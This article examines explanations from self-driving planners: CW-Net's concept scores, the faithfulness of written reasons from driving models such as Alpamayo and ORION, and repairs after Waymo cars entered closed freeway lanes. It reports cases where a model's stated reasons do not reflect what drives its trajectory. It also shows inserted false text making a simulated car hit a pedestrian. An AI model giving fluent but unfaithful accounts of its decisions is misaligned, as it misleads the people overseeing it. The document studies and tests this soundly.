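The original planner turns the scene and each candidate trajectory into a list of numbers, and its last layer turns that list into a reward. CW-Net replaces the last layer with two new parts. A concept classifier, C, gives each candidate a score for every named concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". A new reward layer, R′, then calculates the reward from those scores alone:

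cᵢ = C(E(h, τᵢ))

r′ᵢ = R′(cᵢ)

The car drives the candidate with the highest reward, as before, and a screen shows that candidate's concept scores as percentages.

The two new parts learn together while the rest of the network stays fixed. The classifier learns to match labels for the type of scene, and the reward layer learns to pick the trajectory the original planner would have picked. According to Zewe, the team's published version used 130 million examples, each with several labelled concepts.

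The preprint reports that the wrapped planner performed within 1 per cent of the original on every driving measure in simulation. The classifier's average recall in naming concepts was 77 per cent, so it found about three-quarters of the scenes that had a given label. Its average precision was only 23 per cent, so most of its reports did not match the label. At those rates, if 100 scenes contained a stopped vehicle, the classifier would find 77 of them and raise about 258 false reports.

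These are preprint figures, and the averages may hide large differences between concepts. Incomplete labels could also make the classifier look worse than it is. The published version still found classification errors, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

### The stop near the pick-up zone

The team ran its road tests on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver drove manually between tests and switched on self-driving at the start of each one. An engineer and a researcher rode along, and a screen showed the detected objects, the planned trajectory and the concept percentages.

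In one test, the car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver assumed the zone was the reason, but the screen showed a high value for "close to another vehicle", suggesting that the car was reacting to parked cars nearby. The driver moved the car further from them by hand and switched self-driving back on. The value fell, and the car drove on.

This result is good evidence against the driver's first explanation but weaker evidence for the second. Moving the car also changed its position in the lane and its view of the scene, and any of these changes could have released it. Moving the parked cars and leaving the test car in place would have been a cleaner test.

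The team also used a different version of CW-Net here, in which the concept classifier ran alongside the planner and did not feed into its choice. The concept on the screen therefore could not have caused the stop, but its value tracked the car's speed across the tests, so it was still useful for prediction. An engineer needs a causal explanation to repair the planner, but a driver can predict a stop without one, just as people can predict rain from a falling barometer.

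### The stop beside the traffic cone

The stop beside the traffic cone is a better test of the full method because the concepts did feed into the planner's choice. "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car braked, and peaked again in the same place after the researchers removed the cone.

Kenny and colleagues aligned the timing of the two runs and compared them. On a scale where zero means identical, the runs differed by 1.12 in the concept and 1.6 in speed, while random events differed by more than 200 on average. The same process therefore almost certainly produced both stops.

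Across the tests, the car tended to slow down when the concept rose above 50 per cent. A safety driver could use that as a rule of thumb without knowing anything about neural networks.

Nobody could tell from the screen why the planner treated an empty road as if it had a stopped vehicle on it. The concept means only that the scene resembled training scenes with that label. The resemblance might have come from the layout of the lot, the map or the car's own speed. An earlier method by members of the same team, the prototype-wrapper network, compares a situation with particular training examples. An engineer shown the closest examples might have seen what they had in common with the empty road. The preprint proposes combining the two methods.

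### The stop for the cyclist

In the cyclist tests, the researchers told the driver to switch on self-driving at whatever speed felt safe. The chosen speed let them measure the driver's confidence without relying on what the driver told them.

The car's backup system stopped it safely every time, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver gradually noticed this and began switching on self-driving from lower speeds.

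A series of safe stops would normally make a driver more confident, so the slower speeds are probably a response to the screen. But the test had only one driver, who knew the researchers were testing explanations, and no one drove without the screen for comparison. The driver also needed several runs to notice the low reading, a delay that could put the first few cyclists at risk on a public road.

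The reading gave the team a reason to investigate whether the planner was ignoring the cyclist, but it was not proof, because the classifier could have missed a concept that the planner was using in another form. The later analysis of the planner's inputs proved that the planner was ignoring the cyclist.

### How far the explanations are faithful

CW-Net explains only the planner's choices, but in the cyclist test the backup system braked the car. That test is a counterexample to a claim that Tomov, one of the study's two senior authors, makes on Motional's website: "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it."

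CW-Net also cannot explain what happens before trajectories are scored. The team dropped a fourth road case after finding that the trajectory generator had caused the car's behaviour.

The guarantee also depends on the wrapped planner driving the car. That planner imitates the original, and the preprint reports a "ranker accuracy" of 94 to 95 per cent, which is apparently how often the two agree on a trajectory. If a company let the original planner drive but displayed the wrapper's concepts, the explanation would be wrong for some of the choices on which the planners disagree. Many of these disagreements would be harmless because the two trajectories are nearly identical, but one could involve the decision that an investigator needs to explain.

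Even when the wrapped planner drives, the percentages can fail to show why it chose a trajectory. Candidates with identical concept scores would get the same reward, so the choice depends on how the scores differ between candidates, but the screen shows only the chosen trajectory's scores. The training labels also give the network little guidance about what those differences should mean, because they describe types of scene.

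In this invented example, the reward is the sum of two raw scores, and the screen converts each raw score into a percentage.

| Candidate | "Approaching stopped vehicle" | "Close to cyclist" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.8 (69%) | −5.5 (0.4%) | −4.7 |
| Drive on | 0.9 (71%) | −6.9 (0.1%) | −6.0 |

The car stops, and the screen shows 69 per cent for the stopped vehicle and almost nothing for the cyclist. A driver would wrongly conclude that the car is stopping for the vehicle. The stopped-vehicle score slightly favours driving on, and the whole advantage of stopping comes from the cyclist score, which is below 1 per cent for both stopping and driving on. The network may have learned to use tiny changes in that score to carry information that has no concept of its own, such as a wet road.

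The published evidence does not establish whether CW-Net does this. The preprint's figures give some reason to suspect that it does, since the reward layer reproduced the original planner's choices very well from concepts that often failed to match their labels. But the original planner may make the same mistakes as the classifier, as it seems to have done beside the cone, in which case a good imitation would need to include them.

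Engineers could check the explanation by changing the concept scores directly. In the example, the car would still brake if both candidates had the same score for "approaching stopped vehicle", which would show that the explanation is misleading. Engineers could also round every percentage to the nearest ten and check whether the planner still makes the same choices. If it drives much worse, it was relying on differences too small for a person to notice on the screen.

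### From persuading people to helping them predict

In the preprint's online study, 120 people learned about the same events from the three road cases. One group saw CW-Net's explanation, and the other saw a generic one so that both had a similar amount to read. Both groups then rated how much they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken belief, for example that the cone had caused the stop.

The group that saw the concepts agreed much less, with an average rating of 3.37 compared with 5.46 in the other group. The gap between the averages was 1.58 times the typical spread of the ratings (Cohen's d), which is very large. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person who saw the concepts would have agreed less than a random person from the other group about 87 per cent of the time.

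This result is weaker than it looks because the study measured whether an explanation could make people give up a belief. It gave them no new situation in which to predict the car. Someone who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" has an obvious reason to stop blaming the cone, whether or not the explanation is true. A confidently worded but false message, such as "approaching steep hill", might have lowered the ratings just as much.

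The published version tests more directly whether explanations help people predict the car. The Rundown describes two online studies, one with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another that analysed 99 people after excluding those who failed attention checks. The second study compared the concepts with information about the car's speed and steering. This is a demanding comparison because falling speed is already a good clue that the car is about to stop. According to The Rundown, concepts improved people's predictions, including during surprising events.

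Nine experts are too few for a precise estimate. If seven of the nine predict a manoeuvre correctly, the true success rate among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 97 per cent. The experts also came from the company that built the planner, so their results may not apply to safety drivers elsewhere.

The team recorded some of the scenes on public roads in Las Vegas while a person drove the car. Tomov's article mentions tests on those roads without making clear that a person was driving. The recordings contain ordinary traffic, which the closed course lacked, but they could not show how a situation would have developed if the planner had been in control. For example, if the planner had stopped the car for a nonexistent vehicle, real vehicles would soon have queued behind it, but the recordings would not include that queue.

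None of these studies shows that CW-Net prevents crashes. A person can predict a mistake correctly and still be too slow to correct it.

### What people need to know, and when

Psychologists divide awareness of a situation into perceiving what is there, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. *Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies this to people in self-driving cars, and argues that they cannot have this awareness without knowing how the car will behave and why. Each part needs different information. A picture of the objects the car has detected helps with perception, a concept such as "approaching stopped vehicle" helps with understanding, and an on-screen line showing the planned path helps with prediction.

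A test therefore has to match the purpose of the display. If the display is meant to help a safety driver take over, asking the driver afterwards why the car stopped measures the wrong thing, because the driver may understand the stop once it is over without having seen it coming.

A good time to explain a car's behaviour may be before the trip. The AAA Foundation's *The impact of drivers mental models of advanced vehicle technologies* studied 78 drivers who used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and slows it behind slower traffic. Drivers who understood the system poorly were slower to switch it off or steer when it reached its limits, and they got closer to the hazard. A modest amount of information about what the system could and could not do produced large differences between the groups.

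That study concerned driver assistance and gave people general knowledge, so its result does not apply directly to live explanations from an automated system. But it provides a baseline for judging them. If five minutes of instruction improves takeovers as much as a display of percentages does, the instruction is better because it takes no attention away from the road.

Drivers who are taught a car's limitations soon forget the ones they do not encounter on the road, and those are often the ones that matter in an emergency. A live display can warn drivers of a rare limitation when it applies, if they have time to act on the warning.

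A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 28 metres in two seconds, so a driver who spends two seconds reading a display may have used up most of the distance needed to stop. The Rundown reports that, according to the CW-Net team's project page, drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and a production version would have to avoid distracting them. The researchers describe the system as a proof of concept, tested on one type of planner in a limited set of situations.

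### How much detail to show

A less detailed explanation is quicker to read but can omit signs of a problem. "Stopping for vehicle ahead" is easier to take in than "approaching stopped vehicle, 72 per cent", but it leaves out the system's uncertainty. In the cyclist tests, a screen that showed only the most active concept would not have revealed the problem, because the sign of it was a missing concept.

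Designers could make that absence easier to see by comparing the planner's concepts with the list of detected objects. If the perception system detects a cyclist but the "close to cyclist" concept stays near zero, the screen could show "cyclist detected, but planner not responding". This message would have shown Motional's driver what took several runs to notice.

Such a warning would be useful only with a better classifier. If the preprint's average recall of 77 per cent applied to cyclists, the planner's concept would stay low for nearly one cyclist in four. Drivers would probably learn to ignore warnings that appeared that often and were mostly followed by a good manoeuvre.

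Passengers in a driverless car usually cannot take over, so when it stops for no visible reason, the message "Waiting for remote help, about one minute" would help them more than a list of concepts. To test an explanation, researchers could ask passengers to predict when the car will start moving again, and record whether they stay in their seats or try to get out into traffic.

Kenny and colleagues suggest that passengers could come to trust a self-driving car more if they understood it better, especially when it drives very cautiously or gets stuck. They did not test this on passengers in a moving driverless car, and the effect may depend on what passengers learn from the explanation. For example, a passenger who learns that the car has stopped for a vehicle that does not exist has good reason to trust it less.

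### Overtrust

Overtrust means relying on a car more than its abilities justify. An explanation can cause it by making the system seem more competent than it is. A screen that correctly labels every cyclist makes a driver think the planner will also avoid every cyclist, but a planner can take a cyclist into account and still leave too little room.

Experience with a driving system does not reliably improve people's understanding of it. Owners of Teslas with Autopilot, a driver assistance system, report trusting it more than non-owners do, but they understand it no better. People who understand it better tend to trust and rely on it less. A company that judges its explanations by how much they raise trust could therefore choose the ones that teach people least.

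A display can help in the cases it was built for and still make driving more dangerous. In an invented example, a car meets 1,000 cyclists and its planner makes a dangerous mistake with 20 of them. Without a display, the safety driver catches 16 of the mistakes and misses four. With a display, ten of the mistakes come with a cyclist reading low enough to worry the driver, who catches all ten. The other ten come with a high reading, so the driver relaxes and catches only four of them. The display therefore raises the number of missed mistakes from four to six.

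An experiment limited to cases like Motional's cyclist would show only the benefit. To measure the harm, researchers also need scenes in which the display looks right but the planner is about to make a mistake.

| | Display is reassuring | Display is worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Planner drives safely | The driver should leave the car alone | The driver may take over needlessly |
| Planner makes a mistake | The driver may fail to take over | The driver should take over |

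The test should also include scenes in which the car drives safely. If it included only the planner's mistakes, a display that frightened people into braking every time would score perfectly, even though it would be useless on the road.

### Designing a fair test

In a simple design, researchers show people recordings that end just before the car acts, ask what it will do in the next few seconds, and compare the answers with what the planner did. The scenes should be new to the participants, because someone who has seen the car stop beside a cone can predict the next stop from memory.

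The comparison groups determine what the result means. A group with no explanation shows how well people predict the car unaided. Comparison with a group that sees speed and steering shows whether the concepts add anything to what an attentive person could notice anyway. Researchers should also give one group plausible explanations taken from a different scene. If that group becomes as confident and as willing to change its mind as the group given the real explanations, then the real ones persuade people for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

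Participants should state how sure they are, because overtrust often appears as confidence without better judgement. One way to score this is the Brier score:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability a person gives for an event, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A person who gives the car an 80 per cent chance of stopping scores 0.04 if it stops and 0.64 if it drives on.

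Suppose two groups each predict seven out of ten manoeuvres correctly. The group without explanations is 70 per cent sure of every answer, and its average Brier score is 0.21 (lower is better). The group with explanations is 95 per cent sure of every answer and scores about 0.27. Counting only correct answers would show no difference between the groups, even though the explanations made people more confident without making their predictions more accurate.

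The number of scenes matters as much as the number of people. If each person answered one question, researchers would need about 150 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 60 to 75 per cent correct. Asking each person about many scenes reduces that number. But researchers who tested a thousand people on only three scenes would still learn little about how well the explanation works in other scenes. If they picked three memorable scenes because the explanation had worked there, the method would be likely to look better than it is. They could avoid this bias by choosing scenes at random from the planner's mistakes before anyone looks at the explanations.

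Recordings cannot show whether a person would react in time, so promising displays also need tests with a real car or a driving simulator. Researchers should record when the driver first looks up, brakes or steers, and how close the car gets to the hazard. They should also measure how long the driver looks at the screen.

The planner should rarely make mistakes in these sessions. If it fails in half of the scenes, participants will expect trouble and be more alert than most people could stay through a normal shift. A realistic test would put people through hours of uneventful driving before the first failure and compare drivers who had the display with drivers who spent the same hours without it.

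## Judging the reasons a car gives in words

Some driving models now explain their actions in sentences such as "slowing for the pedestrian on the left", which most people can take in faster than a row of concept percentages. The wording does not show whether a sentence gives the real reason for the car's action, so engineers have to find out how the model produced the sentence and then test it.

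### Where the text comes from

In the oldest designs, one network drives and a separate network describes the drive afterwards, so the description cannot affect the manoeuvre. Other designs use a single network that produces both text and a trajectory at the same time. A pedestrian can influence both, but the text need not mention what influenced the trajectory. Many recent models generate their reasons first, and the trajectory planner takes them as input along with the camera images.

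Reasons written before the trajectory can affect it, but they may not, because the planning part also receives the images and the car's recent motion and may use only those.

A sentence can also be true without affecting the driving. If a pedestrian causes both the braking and the sentence about braking, the sentence names the right cause even though the car would have braked without writing the sentence. Checking whether the stated reason is the real one therefore takes a different test from checking whether writing it down changed the driving.

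### From BDD-X to LingoQA

Early work used the first design. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced BDD-X, a collection of driving videos with written explanations. Paid annotators described what the car did and, separately, why it did so, for example "because the school bus in front of it is stopping". The videos show human drivers, as *X-Blocks* (2026) notes, so each justification is an onlooker's guess at another person's reasons. A network trained on these guesses learns to write what an onlooker would write, even if the driving network responds to something else.

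Kim's team tried to connect the two networks through their attention maps. According to *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023), one version made the explaining network use the driving network's map. Another gave it a separate map and penalised differences between the two maps. Both versions control which parts of the image the explaining network uses, but not what it writes. If both networks attend to a junction with a red light and a pedestrian, the text may name the pedestrian even if the driving network responded to the light.

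Wayve's LINGO-1 (2023) commented on driving without controlling the car, while LINGO-2 (2024) both commented and drove. In *LingoQA* (2023), Marcu, Chen and colleagues at Wayve collected 28,000 short video scenarios and 419,000 annotations, and built a public test of how well models understand road scenes. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of the time, answered 59.6 per cent of the test questions truthfully, compared with 96.6 per cent for people.

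Researchers still use the LingoQA test set, which *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) describes as 500 questions about 100 scenarios. The test grades a model's answers without comparing them with a trajectory, so a high score is evidence that the model can describe a road scene, but not evidence of why it drives as it does.

### How Alpamayo-R1 learned to give reasons

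Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, the predecessor of Alpamayo 1.5, first writes a short "chain of causation" that links a driving decision to its causes. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the part of the model that plans the trajectory reads the internal states for the images, the car's recent motion and the written reasons together, at every layer.

To train it, Nvidia needed examples of good reasons. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) criticises earlier collections for vague descriptions and for citing events that happened after the decision, a mistake that annotators make easily when they can watch the whole clip. Nvidia's annotators followed a stricter procedure:

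1. Start from a clip with a clear decision and a marked moment, usually half a second before the car changes its behaviour.
2. Using only the two seconds before that moment, list what could have influenced the decision, such as a red light or a cyclist.
3. Watch the next six seconds and choose the decision from a fixed list, which includes yielding, changing lanes and moving over slightly within the lane.
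4. Write an explanation that links the decision to causes from step 2.

The annotators also had to prefer the immediate cause of an action. If a car stopped behind another car at a red light, they had to give the car ahead as the reason, rather than the light.

People wrote or checked about a tenth of the labels for the 700,000 video segments, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 produced the rest. Nvidia also used GPT-5 to grade the labels, through true-or-false questions on 2,000 samples, and its grading matched people's 92 per cent of the time. The structured labels scored 132.8 per cent higher for cause and effect than free-form text. Using the same model to write and grade labels may have inflated that increase.

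The procedure rules out events that happened too late to be the cause, but the labels are still guesses about why the recorded driver acted. If a driver slowed for a pothole that the annotator missed, the annotator may name a cyclist as the cause instead.

Nvidia then used reinforcement learning to make the text and the trajectory agree. A program converts the planned trajectory into simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and compares them with the behaviour described in the text. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise. Another AI model grades the reasons from 0 to 5 against the reference label. The table shows Nvidia's results as it added each reward.

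| Training | Grade for reasons (0–5) | Agreement between text and trajectory | Distance from the human's path (metres) | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 | 6.9 |
| Plus reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 | 5.8 |
| Plus reward for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 | 6.2 |
| Plus reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 | 3.7 |

Rewarding the system only for giving good reasons improved the text but made it a less accurate description of the driving. A company that judged the explanations only by reading them would have seen the improvement and missed the loss of accuracy.

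The agreement reward fixed that problem, but it checks only the action, so "slowing for the pedestrian" and "slowing for the red light" get the same reward if the car slows. The model can also get the reward by fitting the text to a trajectory it would have chosen anyway, so a score of 0.85 does not show that the reasons shaped the driving.

### What the reported gains establish

All of Nvidia's driving results for Alpamayo-R1 come from the company's internal recordings and its own simulator, and mostly from a small version with 0.5 billion parameters. The model that outsiders can download is much larger. Nvidia says the part of Alpamayo 1.5 that writes the reasons has 8.2 billion parameters and the part that plans has 2.3 billion.

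The main comparison is between models trained on the same clips, with and without written reasons. Each model proposed six trajectories per scene, and Nvidia measured how far the closest one lay from the human driver's path over six seconds. On difficult scenes the average was 0.868 metres with reasons and 0.994 without, which Nvidia reports as a 12 per cent improvement. On a broader set of scenes it was 0.794 metres with reasons and 0.834 without.

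Nvidia also trained a model that wrote short labels for the car's actions but gave no causes. Its error averaged 0.928 metres on the difficult scenes, so about half of the improvement came from naming the action alone.

In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11 per cent of runs, down from 17 per cent. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 per cent, but the margins of error were 3 and 2 points, so the drop could easily be chance. The paper's abstract gives the reduction in close encounters as 35 per cent, but its results section gives 25 per cent for close encounters and 35 per cent for leaving the road. The average distance between events that were the car's fault hardly changed, at 0.87 kilometres against 0.86.

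Nvidia also reports that a test car handled city streets without human intervention, but it gives no distance.

Even a solid gain would not show that the model uses its reasons while driving. Learning to write about cyclists may teach the model to notice them, and it might then drive just as well if someone deleted the text. Researchers have to change the text and see whether the car drives differently.

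### Deleting and replacing the reasons

One approach is to train models with and without particular kinds of information, as *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) did with driving agents based on vision-language models. Leaving out the written reasoning changed their planning scores only slightly, while leaving out the car's motion and navigation data lowered them greatly. This suggests that those agents hardly needed the reasoning. But because the comparison is between separately trained models, it cannot show what the text did in a model that had learned to use it.

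Manalu and colleagues instead edited the text inside finished models. They deleted it or rewrote it to call for a different manoeuvre, then measured how far the planned trajectory moved. Because a model may react to any change of wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They again used the effect of blanking the cameras for comparison. They tested the Alpamayo models and AutoVLA on 349 real driving events, and ORION, another open model, on 799 scenes from a different dataset. The table gives the average movement of the trajectory in metres.

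| Model | Text deleted | Text calls for a different manoeuvre | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.639 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.178 | −0.018 | 2.41 |

Missing text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than text with the wrong meaning did. For ORION, an instruction to do something else had no more effect than a paraphrase.

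Changing the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's reasons did change its trajectory, though the largest effect was only about a fifth of that from blanking the cameras. Deleting the reasons moved the trajectory no further than rewording them did. The model could apparently reach much the same plan from the images alone, but a false reason could still change that plan. Its text can therefore influence the driving without being necessary for a particular decision.

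In a simulator study, *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a much larger influence. They replaced three models' stated reasons while the models drove in CARLA. They first checked that putting each model's own text back through the same procedure left its planned trajectory essentially unchanged. Then, while Alpamayo 1.5 drove on an empty road, they gave it a sentence about a stationary car. After 5.9 seconds, it had travelled 20.1 metres less than it did with its own text. A sentence about a pedestrian reduced the distance by 14.9 metres.

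The same model sometimes wrote about hazards that did not exist and stopped for them. On one empty suburban route, it described speed bumps and animals, got stuck and failed to finish in all four trials. When the researchers replaced its reasons with an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time. The written reasons were a faithful explanation of the decision to stop because they helped cause it, even though they described the road incorrectly.

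ORION gave the opposite result. Its text and its driving agreed in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the scene and the distance, but the meaning of the text did not affect the driving. One passage ORION had written shortened the planned path by 0.437 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated over and over shortened it by 0.846 metres. Text about a pedestrian blocking the lane made the car drive faster. The text and the driving agreed because both responded to the same images.

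CARLA looks unlike the real roads in Alpamayo's training data. Nguyen and colleagues expect that this made the images influence Alpamayo less and the text influence it more, so they treat the Alpamayo effects as an upper limit. The difference in appearance may also be why Manalu and colleagues found a smaller effect on real recordings.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested two driving models by inserting reasons for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration into the same scene. The trajectories stayed nearly identical as long as the model had either the images or the car's recent motion. A test of one model's reasons is therefore weak evidence about another's.

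In both studies that compare them, Alpamayo 1.5 responds to its text more strongly than Alpamayo-R1, probably because it was trained with reinforcement learning and the public version of R1 was not. Manalu and colleagues describe this as the only difference between the two models, but Nguyen and colleagues mention that version 1.5 also has more training data and a stronger language model, and NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5* (2026) also lists a newer language model. Any of these changes could have contributed. Neither study covers Alpamayo 2 Super, a later model listed in NVIDIA's *LLM Info*.

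### Checking the text against the trajectory

A simpler check compares a model's text with its trajectory, without altering the model. Manalu and colleagues picked out scenes in which the text committed to going left or right, then checked whether the trajectory ended on that side. AutoVLA's trajectory matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. The match was no better than chance for Alpamayo 1.5 (71 of 155 scenes) and Alpamayo-R1 (59 of 121).

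The comparison may be unfair to the Alpamayo models. Their text often describes a small move round an obstacle, and a car that edges left past a lorry may be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the trajectory. If the road bends right, the car could even finish to the right of where it started. A better test would measure the car's position relative to its lane as it passed the obstacle.

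AutoVLA's text and trajectory may match well because both follow the driving instruction it receives, such as to turn left. They would then match even if the trajectory did not depend on the text, which is roughly what the deletion and rewriting tests suggest.

The models did better on the object-removal test. In 425 cases across three models, Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had named as its reason and had the model write new reasons. The new text never described the erased object as still there, so the models were evidently not repeating stock phrases regardless of the scene. But the new trajectory did not always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it was moving right for a stopped truck, then that it was moving left for another vehicle, but its planned path stayed about the same.

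### A car reports that it slowed for a pedestrian

Suppose a car slows from 40 to 20 kilometres per hour before a right turn, and its log contains the sentence "Slowing for the pedestrian at the kerb". An investigator can check the sentence against the sensor recordings and then replay the scene.

| What to check | Supports the sentence | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor recordings | The pedestrian was visible before the car began to slow | Nobody was there, or the pedestrian appeared only later |
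| Time of the text | The model wrote it before or with the plan to slow | It first appears after the car has slowed |
| Replay without the pedestrian | The car keeps its speed | The car slows just as much |
| Replay without the turn | The car still slows | The car keeps its speed |
| Replays with the pedestrian further from the road | The car slows less | The distance makes no difference |
| Other trips | The car slows for pedestrians on straight roads too | It slows at this turn whether or not anyone is there |

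No single row settles the matter, because the pedestrian and the turn may each have been enough. These invented results show how a sensible sentence can fail:

| Replay | Planned speed (km/h) | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20 | Slowing for the pedestrian |
| Pedestrian removed | 22 | Slowing for the turn |
| Route changed to straight on | 37 | Slowing for the pedestrian |
| Both changes | 40 | Keeping speed on a clear road |

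The text fits the scene in every replay. However, the pedestrian accounts for only 2 or 3 kilometres per hour of the slowing, and the turn accounts for almost all the rest. The original sentence is misleading, but a reviewer who checked only whether the text changed with the scene would have accepted it.

The investigator could also leave the pedestrian in the images and replace the car's explanation with "the road is clear". If the car still slows, the wording of the explanation did not control the speed. The car's original explanation could still be true, since the pedestrian could have affected the trajectory directly through the images.

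### The case for and against language

People without technical training can read a sentence and object to it. A passenger who reads "stopping for the school bus" while looking at a delivery van can report the mistake, which would be hard to do from a heat map. But being easy to read also makes a false reason more convincing. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review, describes a study in which written explanations increased trust, and warns that explanations and decisions do not necessarily correlate.

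Text is also easy to search. After a car passes a school bus illegally, a company could search millions of log entries for "school bus" and find similar encounters within minutes. The search would miss every encounter where the model's text doesn't mention the bus. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, when a red light was 10 to 20 metres away, only about half of Alpamayo 1.5's outputs mentioned it. The company could fill some of these gaps by also searching the list of detected objects. Cases where the list includes a bus but the text doesn't would be worth examining.

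Engineers could also catch a bad reason before the car acts on it. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) proposes a system that monitors a model's reasoning as it runs and corrects parts of it without retraining the model. The correction helps only if the car's trajectory depends on the written reasoning.

The main objection is that fluent text can hide a different cause. Developers can respond by training the model to depend on its stated reasons. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a reward for this:

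r = tanh(α[p(â | o, z) − average of p(â | o, z̃)])

Here o is what the model observes, z is its own reasoning, z̃ is substitute reasoning, and p is the probability the model gives to its chosen trajectory â. The number α sets how strongly the reward responds to a difference in probability, and tanh keeps the reward between −1 and 1. If the trajectory has a probability of 0.6 with the model's own reasoning and an average of 0.2 with substitutes, the difference is 0.4 and the reward is positive. If substituting the reasoning does not change the probability, the reward is zero.

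This reward does not require the reasons to be true, and making a car depend more on its text creates a new danger that false text will mislead it. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb in front of Alpamayo 1.5, which always stopped when they did not alter its text. When they made the text say that the road was clear, the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, it did so in three of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. ORION's driving does not depend on what its text means, which would protect it from this kind of error but also makes the text useless as an explanation. A separate safety layer that does not use the text could limit the harm if it detects the pedestrian.

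Writing out reasons also takes time. On the workstation graphics card that Nvidia tested, Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to produce a trajectory, including 70 milliseconds to write an explanation of 40 tokens (words or parts of words). A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about a metre in those 70 milliseconds. Nvidia treats 100 milliseconds as the usual limit for real-time driving, which leaves almost no time for a longer explanation. At the same rate, the whole process would take about 169 milliseconds with 80 tokens.

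Nvidia suggests that future models could write reasons only in dangerous or ambiguous situations. That would save time on empty roads, but a model that fails to recognise a hazard would also fail to write about it. A developer could instead generate the text after the trajectory, without delaying the driving. The text could not then influence that decision, so investigators would have to treat it like the onlookers' descriptions in BDD-X.

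## Repairing a behaviour and checking the repair: closed freeway lanes

Once engineers can explain a bad decision, they have to stop the car from repeating it without causing new mistakes. A full repair has seven steps, and each should leave evidence that people outside the company can check.

| Step | What the company does | Evidence it should leave |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Keeps its cars away from the situation | The rule, when it began, and how many cars broke it |
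| Find the cause | Traces each event through perception, prediction and planning | A named cause and a counterfactual test that supports it |
| Change | Alters the software, the maps or the operating rules | A list of changes, each matched to a cause |
| Replay | Runs the recorded events again | Results for every event with the old and new software |
| Vary | Changes the layout, lighting, signs and traffic | Failure rates for each kind of change |
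| Release in stages | Updates a few cars first | Software versions, encounters at each stage, and a rule for stopping |
| Monitor | Looks for the old behaviour and for side effects | Failures per encounter before and after |

### What the steps can and cannot prove

The restriction comes first because it protects people while engineers look for the cause, but restrictions can fail too. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an October 2025 case in which a routing error sent a Waymo car that was not qualified for freeways onto Route 101 in San Francisco. The car could not continue and stopped in the right-hand lane. About two minutes later, an SUV going round it hit a pickup, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 metres) onto the road below.

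Replaying old events shows whether the new software handles them, but the software may still fail in slightly different ones. In this invented example, a lorry is merging too close to a car, which can escape through a gap between cones. The car takes whichever option has the lower penalty. Staying in the lane has a penalty of 6 points. The penalty for using the gap is 20 points times the estimated probability that the lane beyond is closed. The estimate is 0.2, so the gap's penalty is 4 points and the car takes it. Engineers raise the 20 points to 50, and in the replay the gap's penalty is 10 points, so the car stays in its lane. At another site the cones stand further apart, and the estimate is only 0.1. The gap's penalty there is 5 points, so the car drives into the closed lane.

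Testers can find such failures by varying the spacing of the cones and by including closures the engineers did not see while working on the fix. If seven cars entered the same closure, setting aside two of those recordings for testing would not be enough, because all seven show nearly the same scene. The tests should also include open lanes beside cones, to check that the fix has not caused phantom braking.

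During the staged release, the most useful figure is the number of failures per encounter with a closed lane. If cars have n independent encounters without a failure, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 such encounters. A hundred cars passing the same row of cones are much weaker evidence than a hundred different closures, because those encounters are not independent.

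### Phoenix and the Bay Area, April and May 2026

Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The industry had long expected freeways to be the easy part because they have no jaywalkers or left turns across traffic, according to a passage from The Verge in Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a planned construction zone. Five more Waymo cars did the same on 19 April. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced "operational mitigations", which included better awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction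 was under way.

The cars in Phoenix entered closed lanes after missing signs at a ramp, while those in the Bay Area drove through gaps between cones. A better list of planned ramp closures could have kept the Phoenix cars out, but might not have helped the Bay Area cars.

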